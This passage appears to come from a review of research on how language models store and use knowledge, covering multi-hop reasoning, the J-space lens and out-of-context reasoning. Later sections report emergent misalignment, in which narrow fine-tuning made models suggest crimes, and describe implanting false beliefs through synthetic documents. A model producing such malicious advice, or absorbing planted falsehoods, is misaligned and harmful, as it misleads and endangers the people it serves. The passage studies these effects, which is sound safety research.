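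Commercial models do much better. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death (86, so radon), and accepted only an immediate answer. The questions joined unrelated facts, and always giving the most common answer would have scored below 5%. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 31% and Gemini 3 Pro 60%. On three-hop questions they scored 3.9%, 7% and 34%. Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions.

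Filler after the question, consisting of the numbers from 1 to 300, helped Opus 4 and Gemini reach these scores. Without it, Gemini scored 46% on two hops and 18% on three. Gemini also has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so Greenblatt used a workaround and estimated a slightly under 10% chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated its score. These were leading models at the start of 2026, and newer ones have since replaced them.

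The format of the task explains part of the difference between the two studies, but in a surprising direction. Greenblatt also gave Claude Opus 4.5 tables of all the facts it might need. With the tables and the problem repeated, it answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. So a commercial model could easily combine facts supplied in the prompt, the kind of task that Allen-Zhu's models failed. From memory, Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4 on the two-hop questions, although it could recall 99.7% of the single facts. This fits the account of late bridges, because attention can fetch a fact from the prompt at many layers, while a fact in the weights is available only in the layers that store it.

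Scale probably matters too. Allen-Zhu saw some sign of the skill only in the largest transformers tested, and expects that larger models may well learn it. But developers change the data and the later training along with the size, so the improvement from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro can't be attributed to size alone. In Karmim and colleagues' experiment, models with 124 million and 774 million parameters failed equally on people who had appeared in training only in plain biographies. Those two sizes cover a narrow range, far below the size of any commercial model.

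For stored facts, the strongest evidence favours exposure, because it comes from experiments that changed which facts the training data combined while keeping the network the same. Greenblatt's results are consistent with this. A model may never have seen Tesla's age connected with radon, but it has probably seen atomic numbers used as the second step in many other combinations, which was enough for Zhang and colleagues' network. Researchers could test this on a commercial model with second facts that it can state but that web text rarely combines with others. If the model did as well on these as on commonly combined facts, exposure would be a poor explanation at that scale.

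Pan and colleagues cite work in which the data needed to learn latent reasoning grew exponentially with the number of hops, although training on examples in a suitable order reduced the amount needed.

### What writing out the steps changes

Once a model has written the word "Tanzania", the network processes it from the first layer up. The second step then works much like answering a direct question about Tanzania's currency, and the network can use the layers where it normally finds that fact. Back-patching and looped networks also give the bridge another pass through those layers, back-patching by editing the network's internal activations and looped networks by running the same layers more than once.

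Filler tokens can't send a bridge that forms at layer 20 back to layer 5. In a standard transformer, a layer can read only what lower layers have computed at earlier positions, so 300 extra tokens add positions for computation but no more layers in sequence. The reason filler helps isn't known, but the network may be attempting the same lookup at many positions, as it may also do when filler improves the recall of single facts.

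The same limit would explain why facts are easier to combine when a network can look them up at the same time. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro immediately gave the right answer in all 128 trials when asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death. Finding the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube adds a lookup that can't start until the sum is ready. On this question, Opus 4.5 failed every time, and Gemini succeeded in 80% of trials with filler and 20% without.

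When Opus 4.5 could reason before answering, it got 96.8% of Greenblatt's questions right, including those with four hops. Pan and colleagues describe attention heads that attend to the steps a model has already written and carry the interim results forward. They also cite a proof that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve certain problems whose number of sequential steps grows with the input. Each written token allows another pass through all the layers, so the number of written steps can grow with the problem.

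A model that writes out its steps must still recall each fact correctly. If it wrongly writes "Kenya" at one step, it will look up the wrong currency at the next. Writing out steps should help little when a question needs only one fact that the model can easily recall. Pan and colleagues report that chains of thought help mainly with mathematics and symbolic logic, and much less on tests of general knowledge.

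A model also does not have to write down every step it takes. Allen-Zhu points out that a model that can make two hops per written step could reason twice as deep with a chain of thought of the same length. Its text would then leave out half of the intermediate facts that led to the answer.

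## Representations that are present but not used

A network can represent the correct answer to a question in a form that a simple probe can read, and still give the wrong answer. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these inert representations from deployable ones, which play a causal role in the network's response to a given context. A representation is flexibly deployable if it also plays a causal role in contexts unlike the one that produced it.

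For example, a vector for Tanzania might be usable when a user asks about money but have no effect when the user asks for a rhyme for "mountain".

### A map that the model can't follow

Lepori and colleagues built on a 2025 finding by Park and colleagues. The finding involves a four-by-four grid with a random common word on each square. A path starts anywhere on the grid and keeps moving to a random neighbouring square, and the words it lands on form a list. The list reads like nonsense, but words from neighbouring squares repeatedly appear next to each other. Once a language model has read enough of the list, its vectors for the words mirror the grid, so words on neighbouring squares have similar vectors, whatever they normally mean.

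One measure of this is the normalised Dirichlet energy:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2}{\sum_{i,j} \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2}.$$

Here $h_i$ is the average vector for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy falls as neighbours move closer together relative to other pairs. Lepori and colleagues reproduced the effect in four open models (three sizes of Gemma 3, and OLMo 2), using grids and straight lines of 16 and 25 squares.

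They then varied when the model had to use the map. When the list began the model's own reply, the model reliably continued it with a neighbouring word. When the list was in the user's message and the model had to give the next word in its reply, it often failed, although only a few tokens separated the list from the reply. The map was about equally good in both conditions.

In a harder task, the list was followed by pairs of words that illustrated a move, such as "two squares down", and the model had to apply the same move to a new word. On the four-by-four grid, the open models got about 40% of answers right, whether the move was one square down or two.

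Even 40% is not far above what simple shortcuts would achieve. For the one-square rule, a model that picked any word it had seen next to the given one would be right 33% of the time. For the two-square rule, a model could pick any word that had not yet appeared in the prompt. Only the eight squares in the top two rows have a square two below them, and the prompt used six of these as examples. The examples and the question together used 13 of the 16 words, and the answer was one of the other three, so this shortcut would also be right a third of the time.

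The models could learn the rule itself. When the prompt described the grid with coordinates for each word, some scored above 75% on the same rules. Lepori and colleagues also found that the vectors for words mirrored the grid less well in the rule's examples, where the model needed the grid, than in the list.

They conclude that the map is "largely inert", but they inferred this from the failures and the vectors, without editing the map. A map that influenced the answer too weakly to make it correct would produce much the same evidence.

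Models that write out their reasoning did better, but only on some tasks. Lepori and colleagues tested two versions each of Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5, which were leading models in 2025. Some did fairly well on lines, but all did very badly on grids. Both Gemini models applied the rules almost perfectly when the prompt described the grid. When asked what structure lay behind a list, they usually mentioned a grid of the right size, but the question didn't require them to place any words on it. Some of their errors may therefore come from failing to work out the map at all. Written reasoning didn't always help. Removing it lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores but sometimes raised those of the smaller Flash model.

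### Worked examples from other grids

Changing the prompt can reduce the same failure. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) put complete worked examples before the question. Each example had its own grid of fruit names in a new arrangement, a random walk over that grid, pairs of fruits illustrating the rule "two squares to the right", and a solved problem. None of the examples showed where any fruit was on the final grid.

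Accuracy rose with the number of examples, up to the maximum of 32, although the gains levelled off. This happened in nine models from seven families, and even when the examples came from grids of a different shape. Lepori and colleagues had tried up to three worked examples without much success, but their examples all used the same arrangement of words.

The examples didn't improve the internal map. A linear probe could tell neighbouring squares from other pairs about equally well with any number of examples, and the Dirichlet energy of the list barely changed. But the examples did change which directions in the network's activity carried the map. Probes trained on runs with many examples couldn't read the map in runs with none, and the subspaces that carried it overlapped less as the difference in the number of examples grew.

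To test whether the model used the map, Matsutani and colleagues erased it. For each word in the list, they changed the vector $h$ to

$$h - \Pi(h - \bar h),$$

where $\bar h$ is the average over all the squares and $\Pi$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the map's subspace. This puts every square at the same place on the map and leaves the rest of the vector alone. They repeated the erasure with newly trained probes, because a network can hold further copies of the information or rebuild it. As a matched control, they made changes of the same size in a random subspace with the same number of dimensions, at right angles to the map.

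Erasing the map lowered the probability of the right answer more than the control did, and the difference was larger when the prompt contained worked examples. The models therefore relied on the map more with the examples. The examples also aligned the words in the rule's pairs more closely with the grid. Lepori and colleagues had found the map fading at those words. In the middle and later layers, a larger share of the attention from the last position went to the list and a smaller share to the pairs.

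The control shows that the effect wasn't just general damage, but it doesn't show that the map mattered more than other task-relevant information. Matsutani and colleagues say that the model still only partly uses the map, and that the examples also help in other ways, such as by teaching the model to eliminate candidates. It is also unclear whether the map's move made it more usable or merely accompanied the improvement. Researchers could test this by moving the map directly, with no examples in the prompt, and checking whether accuracy rises.

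### From the prompt to the weights

All the information these models had about the grids came from the prompt, not their weights. The taxi network, whose map was in its weights, had already shown that an accurate map doesn't guarantee a right answer. The grid experiments also make it plausible that the text around a question affects whether a network uses knowledge stored in its weights.

These failure rates don't carry over to stored knowledge, which should generally be easier to use. Each small correction during pretraining adjusts both the layers that store a fact and the layers that later use it, but pretraining didn't prepare any layer to use a map that places arbitrary words next to each other. How easily a network uses stored knowledge depends on how it was trained to use it, as Zhang and colleagues showed with isolated facts. Lepori and colleagues suggest that making the grid available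 to earlier layers, much as back-patching does for a bridge entity, might partly fix the model's failure to use it.

### The Jacobian lens

Some stored knowledge is available for many different purposes, and researchers at Anthropic have looked for what distinguishes it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) first searched for representations that a model could put into words if the occasion arose. They worked mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model.

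Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects what the model says. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ the vector that leaves the last layer at the same position or a later one. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in the second vector changes when each number in the first changes slightly. The lens uses an average of such tables over 1,000 texts and over the positions within them:

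$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The model uses the matrix $W_U$ to turn its final vector into scores for tokens. The function norm rescales the vector, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The lens lists the words that a pattern of activity tends to make the model say, now or later. Averaging over unrelated texts removes effects specific to any one text.

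An older method, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$ and treats the vector at an intermediate layer as if it were the final one. An explainer, *J-Space* (2026), compares the two methods on a small Gemma model with 34 layers, using a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appears only after layer 26 with the logit lens, while "spiders" appears at layer 21 with the Jacobian lens and is the top word from layer 22 to layer 24.

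The lens gives each token in the vocabulary a direction in the residual stream. There are more tokens than dimensions, so one could build practically any vector by combining enough of these directions. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of vectors one can build by adding positive amounts of only a few directions, usually no more than 25, which is roughly how many are meaningfully active at once. The J-space part never accounts for more than 10% of the activity's variance. As *J-Space* points out, this doesn't mean that the J-space takes up a tenth of the network's dimensions or contains a tenth of its information.

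### A small part with most of the effect

In one test, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, "soccer" was prominent in the lens. When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction and changed nothing else, the model said "rugby".

Researchers tested whether the J-space was special by using concept vectors that didn't come from the lens. For each concept, they recorded the model's activity as it was about to respond to a request such as "Tell me about rugby" and subtracted the average over other concepts. They then split each vector into its J-space part, which carried only 6% to 7% of the variance, and the remainder, and scaled both to the same size. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%. When they also held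 the relevant J-space activity at its original values, swapping the remainder had no effect.

This result follows partly from the method, since the lens selects directions for their effect on the model's output. More surprisingly, the same directions affect the answer even when the model never outputs the word. Asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model answers 8. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changes the answer to 6.

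The researchers repeated the comparison on 90 two-hop questions, using vectors for the unstated intermediate fact. Swapping the J-space part of these vectors changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when they held the J-space activity for that fact fixed. These swaps resemble the earlier swap of Texas for California in the Dallas prompt, but here a single general method supplies the directions.

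The model seems to represent the spider before it computes the number of legs, because swapping the intermediate fact ("spider") worked about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer ("8"). If the direction for "spider" simply contained a little of the answer, both swaps should work at the same depth.

### France and China

The clearest example of a representation that a model can use for different tasks involves several questions about France. The model normally gives the country's capital, language and continent correctly. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced its representation of France with that of China, using the same swap for each question, the answers became Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) adds a question about currency, which the model answered with "yuan" after the swap. Anthropic argues that if the model kept a separate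 copy of the country for each kind of question, the swap could have changed at most one of the answers.

That argument works for France, but the wider results are mixed. The researchers tried 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words. The swap produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and in 101 at double strength. It worked most often for countries and least often for number words. It failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space before the swap. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in a way that doesn't match the directions for single tokens.

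Some measurements suggest why one representation can serve so many purposes. The middle feed-forward layers amplified the lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, but did not amplify the outputs of individual neurons in this way. The researchers also found a small group of attention heads that copy J-space content from one position to another. These heads make up about 1% of the heads in the relevant layers. Switching them off reduced the model's success rate at reporting an artificially inserted concept from 54% to 9%, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads had no such effect.

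### Tasks that don't need the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked to name the language, the model now answered "French". When asked for a famous author who wrote in it, the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passages in fluent Spanish and still detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish text.

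"Spanish" was about equally prominent in the lens in all these tasks, but evidence from an intervention suggests that the model could use this representation to name an author and did not use it to continue the text. The continuation clearly depended on the passage being in Spanish, so the model must have relied on another representation of the language. An inert representation, one the model doesn't use for the task, can therefore be a second copy of information that the network is using elsewhere.

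Sometimes the J-space copy appears only when a task requires it. When the model continued text with lines of a fixed width, it broke lines at about the right place, but no character counts appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered 46. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties changed the answer to 65. The same swap didn't move the line breaks when the model was only continuing the text.

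In a broader test, the researchers suppressed the ten most active lens directions at every position, except those for words the model was likely to say next. The strongest suppression reduced accuracy on two-hop questions to near zero. Scores barely changed when the model answered multiple-choice questions, judged sentiment or found answers in a given passage. Its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model with its J-space intact.

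Suppressing the J-space sharply reduced performance on TriviaQA, a quiz that requires the model to produce the answer itself, but did not affect performance on multiple-choice questions. This contrast looks like the difference Calderon and colleagues found between producing a fact and recognising it. It also complicates Anthropic's description of simple factual recall as something the model can do without the J-space. On school mathematics problems, suppression reduced performance much less when the model wrote out its working, perhaps because the text then contained the intermediate results.

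### Responses from other researchers

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace, an idea from neuroscience. The theory holds that many specialised processes in the brain run in parallel, and that a small selection of information enters a shared workspace that they can all read. It is meant to explain consciousness, but researchers can study how a network uses its representations without settling questions about consciousness.

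*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains three invited responses published with the paper. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, see close parallels between the J-space and the brain's workspace in their limited capacity, wide connections and role in flexible tasks. They also point out differences. The brain's workspace sustains its contents through loops of activity, which a transformer lacks within a single pass through its layers. The J-space's 25 active concepts are also far more than the three or four items usually estimated for human working memory. But many of the 25 overlap, and only about six were present at a time when the model read lists of unrelated words.

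Butlin and colleagues, who study possible consciousness in AI, accept that some representations are unusually accessible but doubt that the paper shows a single system behind them. Some could be accessible because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with fiction, through separate mechanisms. They add that the lens was built to find directions with large effects on output, so it would be expected to find influential ones. If there are several mechanisms, a model could be much better at using its knowledge of some subjects than others, which would fit the gap between countries and number words.

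Nanda, who had worked on Othello-GPT, finds the evidence for some kind of shared working memory compelling and reports reproducing the core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. The translation experiments worked, but those on arithmetic and planning rhymes failed, possibly because the replication had errors or the model was weaker. On two-hop questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate fact. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and involved closely related pairs such as France and Paris, so swapping the country partly swapped the capital. The Qwen results therefore don't confirm that the model used a separate intermediate step.

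Gurnee and colleagues also note that the basic lens covers only concepts that have a single token. A name like Kilimanjaro, which may take several, would have no direction of its own. The researchers have begun to extend the method to longer names. The lens also gives an unstructured list, so it can show that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are active, but not how the model relates them. Some of the lists make no sense to the researchers. They also don't know what causes a representation to enter the J-space, and they can't predict whether a new task will depend on that space.

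## Conclusions that no training document states

In most of the earlier experiments on stored knowledge, some training document stated each fact. A model can also learn things that no document states. For example, after training on thousands of records of the distance between an unnamed mountain and various cities, it might be able to identify the mountain as Kilimanjaro.

Out-of-context reasoning means drawing a conclusion from facts that appeared in training but not in the prompt. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes it from two simpler abilities, using the example of a model that replies in German to an English question about the weather. If the prompt tells the model to use German, the model is only following its context. If the training data paired the same prompt with a German reply, the model may have memorised the reply.

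In one example, a training document states that a company called Latent AI makes a chatbot called Pangolin, and another states that Pangolin answers in German. The prompt then asks how Latent AI's chatbot would respond. That prompt shares no keywords with the document about German, so matching words isn't enough for the model to work out that the reply should be in German.

The two-hop questions about stored facts were a simple case of drawing a conclusion that no training document states. Models sometimes also have to act on a description, or combine thousands of observations that each reveal little.

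### Acting on a description

Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots and gave each a task. Pangolin answers in German, for instance, and Aardvark gives the international calling code of a country. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of the chatbots, with no examples of their answers, then prompted it to answer as one of them and checked whether it did that chatbot's task.

When the training data repeated each description 300 times in the same words, the model succeeded at most 6% of the time. It had scored 2% before training, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in their grading. Replacing the copies with 300 rewordings of each description raised accuracy to 17%. Without the rewordings, adding examples of other chatbots doing other tasks made no difference. Varied wording had helped in the same way with the invented biographies.

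Recalling a description was easier than acting on it. Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions in response to new questions, but larger models were better at acting on them. Some of that advantage comes from skill at the tasks rather than memory, because the smaller models also did worse when the description was in the prompt.

When the prompt mentioned only the company, the model had to combine two documents, and the best average score was 9%. But with one version of the prompt, GPT-3 models answered most questions in German, which would be hard to explain unless they had combined the documents.

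Such a weak tendency can still have large effects if later training rewards it. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the descriptions and then trained it with rewards to write film reviews. A review earned up to one point for positive sentiment and ten more for being in German, which the prompt didn't mention. After 500 steps, the model wrote in German 88% of the time. A control model whose training data had left out the descriptions of Pangolin never learned to earn the bonus. Presumably the descriptions made the first model write in German occasionally, and the reward then made it do so more often.

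### A city from its distances

The training data stated Pangolin's language, but in *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could learn something that was only implicit in the data. They gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos codenames such as "City 50337", and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving the city's distance or direction from a known place.

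A distance of 16,900 km from Sydney puts the city on a large circle. A second distance usually narrows this to two points, and a third shows which one is correct. But the researchers added noise to the distances so that they wouldn't exactly match any the model had memorised. They also left out known places within 2,000 km of the city, because including them would have revealed the answer.

When asked which city a codename stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. They also gave the right local food a 57% probability when the other options came from neighbouring countries. No training example asked for a city's name or mentioned food. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers measured how often the models gave the same answers when asked about other codenames. The models consistently scored above this baseline.

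Another of their tasks resembles the earlier example of guessing which coin produced a record of tosses, but with the tosses spread over the training data. It takes at least 122 tosses to distinguish, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. The models weren't good at stating the bias, but those trained on the 80% coin assigned a higher probability to "0.8" than those trained on the 70% coin. This difference was reliable enough to identify the coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models.

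Results for arithmetic functions were mixed. After training on single input-output pairs from functions with random names, models could write a correct definition for most of the simple functions, and even for $x + 883$, which is unlikely to be common in pretraining data. They struggled with functions that both multiply and add. They could work backwards from an output to an input, which seems to contradict the reversal curse, but the researchers suggest the models used what they had learned in pretraining about inverting functions. When models had to apply one learned function to the result of another, they scored only 6 percentage points above the baseline.

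In the hardest version, the data came from two unnamed functions at once. Models identified the right pair more often than the baseline but still did poorly. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both. They still describe the ability as unreliable, and the models they tested are now old.

### The same facts in the prompt

Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 training examples in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. The model did worse this way, and it essentially failed on the city and coin tasks. They take this as evidence that the fine-tuned models had worked out the city during training, rather than recalling the distances and solving the problem when asked.

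Language models usually make better use of facts stated in ordinary sentences when the facts are in the prompt than when the models were trained on them. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same documents either through fine-tuning or in the prompt. In one test, the model had to pick the name that fitted a description of a fictional celebrity. The fine-tuned model scored near zero because it always chose names that had come last in its training sentences. With all the documents in the prompt, the model was almost perfect.

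Their most realistic test used a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, copied from the real world but with nonsense words replacing the real names. For example, the documents might state that "gruds" are "abmes" and "abmes" are "rony", and the test was whether the model could conclude that gruds are rony. Fine-tuning alone did better than chance, even on reversals, probably because other facts in the hierarchy supported the right answer. Putting the documents in the prompt still worked better overall, but it hardly helped with categories about which the documents stated only one fact.

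The two studies differ in what the model had to do with the documents. To work out whether gruds are rony, a model only has to combine two sentences from the prompt through attention. To locate a city from dozens of noisy distances in the prompt, GPT-3.5 had to do the calculation in one pass, because the researchers didn't let it write out its reasoning. Fine-tuning could instead adjust the model a little for every distance.

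It is less clear why fine-tuning on sentences generalises so narrowly. *Latent learning* (2025) suggests that a network can apply what it stores in its weights mainly to tasks or formats similar to the one it was trained on, while it can use a retrieved record of the original experience for new purposes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues' results on isolated facts fit this idea.

Lampinen and colleagues narrowed the gap by having a model read the training documents in its prompt and write rewordings, reversals and further inferences, which they added to the fine-tuning data. A model fine-tuned on the enlarged set did about as well as one given the documents in its prompt, and often better. This method takes more computation before training. It works partly because the added documents state many of the conclusions outright, so the model needs less out-of-context reasoning.

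### Tracing an answer to training documents

Researchers designed these experiments so that they would know what was in the fine-tuning data. For an ordinary answer, they could in principle remove one document from the pretraining data, retrain the model and see how much less probable the answer became. Influence functions estimate the result without another training run.

Suppose training finds the parameters $\theta^\star$ that minimise the average loss $L$, the prediction error, over $N$ documents. Now give one document $x$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$:

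$$\theta^\star(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(x_i,\theta) + \epsilon\, L(x,\theta)\right].$$

As $\epsilon$ grows from zero, the best parameters start to move at a rate of $-H^{-1}\nabla L(x,\theta^\star)$. Here $\nabla L$ is the gradient, which gives the change in loss for a small change in each parameter, and $H$ describes how sharply the average loss curves around its minimum. With a single parameter, one can picture the loss as a valley, and extra weight on one document moves the bottom of a steep valley less than that of a shallow one. If $f$ is the log-probability of an answer, the document's influence on it is

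$$I_f(x) = -\nabla f(\theta^\star)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(x,\theta^\star).$$

A positive value means that more weight on the document would make the answer more probable.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, $H$ would be a table of about $5 \times 10^{19}$ numbers. EK-FAC approximates it by treating the layers as independent and considering only the feed-forward ones. The derivation also assumes that training reached the minimum, which doesn't happen with large models. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply EK-FAC influence functions to large language models. They checked their estimates against a version of the question that doesn't assume training reached the minimum. They found that larger models rely on documents more abstractly connected to the answer. Their results concern pretrained models,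 so they show how an answer became possible but not why a finished assistant gave it.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the method to compare factual recall with reasoning. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on how two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones.

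For the factual questions, the answer appeared in at least one of the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the mathematical questions, it almost never did, even when the answer was elsewhere in the sample. Instead, the influential documents often showed how to solve that kind of problem. For most questions about the slope of a line, several of the top 100 or so documents gave a procedure for calculating it, as a formula or as code.

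A document that influenced a model's answer to one slope question also tended to influence the model's answers to slope questions with different numbers. Ruis and colleagues found this pattern in three of the four combinations of model and task, but not among factual questions. Individual documents also usually influenced mathematical answers less than factual ones.

This is good evidence that the models weren't looking up memorised solutions. In a separate check, the researchers removed influential documents from a fine-tuning set and retrained the smaller model. Its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed random documents. But they searched only 2.5 billion of the pretraining tokens, so influential documents outside the sample could have contained some of the answers. The results also don't show what the models learned from the procedures. A network could turn many worked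 examples into one general method or into a bag of heuristics like the one Nikankin and colleagues found for arithmetic.

### Broad changes from narrow data

Fine-tuning can also teach a model more than its developers intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on Python tasks in which the assistant's answers contained security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, a result the researchers called emergent misalignment.

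Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced emergent misalignment at OpenAI and extended it to training on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When GPT-4o had been trained on bad advice about cars and was asked for ten ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on good advice about the same topics had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice.

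Rewarding o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers also produced the effect, and its chains of thought sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy" character. A reward contains far less information than a written example, so the researchers suspect that the training drew on something already in the model.

To look for it, they broke GPT-4o's activity into 2.1 million features and compared the features before and after fine-tuning. Ten features controlled the misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which they call a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed the behaviour.

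*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a follow-up study in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to give outdated names for birds. The model began to answer as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Narrow training data can evidently shift a model's behaviour in ways that aren't malicious, too.

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) showed in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* that such cases are easy to find. Their program found 6,575 small sets of questions and answers that look like ordinary training data but produce one of eight chosen behaviours, such as answering as if from the nineteenth century. The researchers tried the nineteenth-century sets on five other models, and 85% of the sets had a significant effect on all five. The effects were often modest, and some disappeared when the researchers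 repeated the training. Machine-learning researchers who read the data and guessed which behaviour it would produce were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Other papers from 2026 confirm emergent misalignment but differ on how robust it is. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on narrow medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers to 27%, 35% and 27% of questions outside those fields, respectively. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes, but cites work in which the measured rate for the same answers changed substantially depending on the judge.

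*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that minor features of the training data mattered a great deal. A few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost immediately, but most of the apparent effect depended on differences in response length. This is a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's finding that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed misalignment in a model trained on insecure code.

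The change is also uneven across topics. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the training data in the model's activity before fine-tuning. Closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness (−1 would be a perfect ordering). That figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer. But in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that activity before fine-tuning predicted which questions would get misaligned answers.

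### Facts implanted through synthetic documents

Emergent misalignment changes how a model behaves. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tests whether training can also change what a model treats as true, and whether the change spreads to related questions. The researchers implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. One was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

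The researchers compared three methods. The first was a persuasive prompt. The second was AlphaEdit, a more recent editing method than ROME that also changes what a model associates with a subject. The third was synthetic document fine-tuning. Another model wrote 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents that assumed the false fact was true, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama on them together with ordinary web text.

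The first test was whether the false fact affected related tasks. The model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompting and synthetic documents both made the false fact influence these tasks, except when the fact was among the most implausible. Editing worked poorly. It often changed one consequence of the fact but not others, as with the edit that changed Apple's head to Sundar Pichai.

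To test how firmly the model held the false beliefs, they told it that its training had included something false, asked it to criticise a text based on the false fact, and had another model argue against it for four turns. Only the beliefs from synthetic documents mostly survived, and the model often defended them with details from the documents. In a test on the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, thinking for up to 1,200 tokens hardly weakened them. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a similar contrast. When models were trained to accept whatever facts appeared in a special part of the prompt, those beliefs gave way more easily to a user's pushback than beliefs from synthetic documents did.

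Beliefs that contradicted basic science were much more fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used that law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Judged by consistency across contexts, the model had two incompatible accounts of gravity, and the task determined which one it used.

Slocum and colleagues also looked for disbelief inside the network. Ordinary truth probes classified most of the implanted statements as true. A stricter probe, trained specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieved a statement, because the synthetic documents used more words that express surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probe may have picked up on traces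 of this.

The results on related tasks are impressive, but the tasks don't test out-of-context reasoning alone. The researchers based the documents on a detailed description of a world in which the false fact was true, and the description included some of that fact's implications. Some documents may therefore have nearly stated the conclusions the model was supposed to infer.

### Inferring a source or adding a direction

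One of the two main explanations for why models generalise so far beyond their training data is that they infer what kind of world or speaker would produce that data. For example, a person who uses bird names from the 1830s probably lives in the nineteenth century, and someone who keeps slipping security holes into code may well be malicious. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes this kind of reasoning as finding a hypothesis that would explain the training data.

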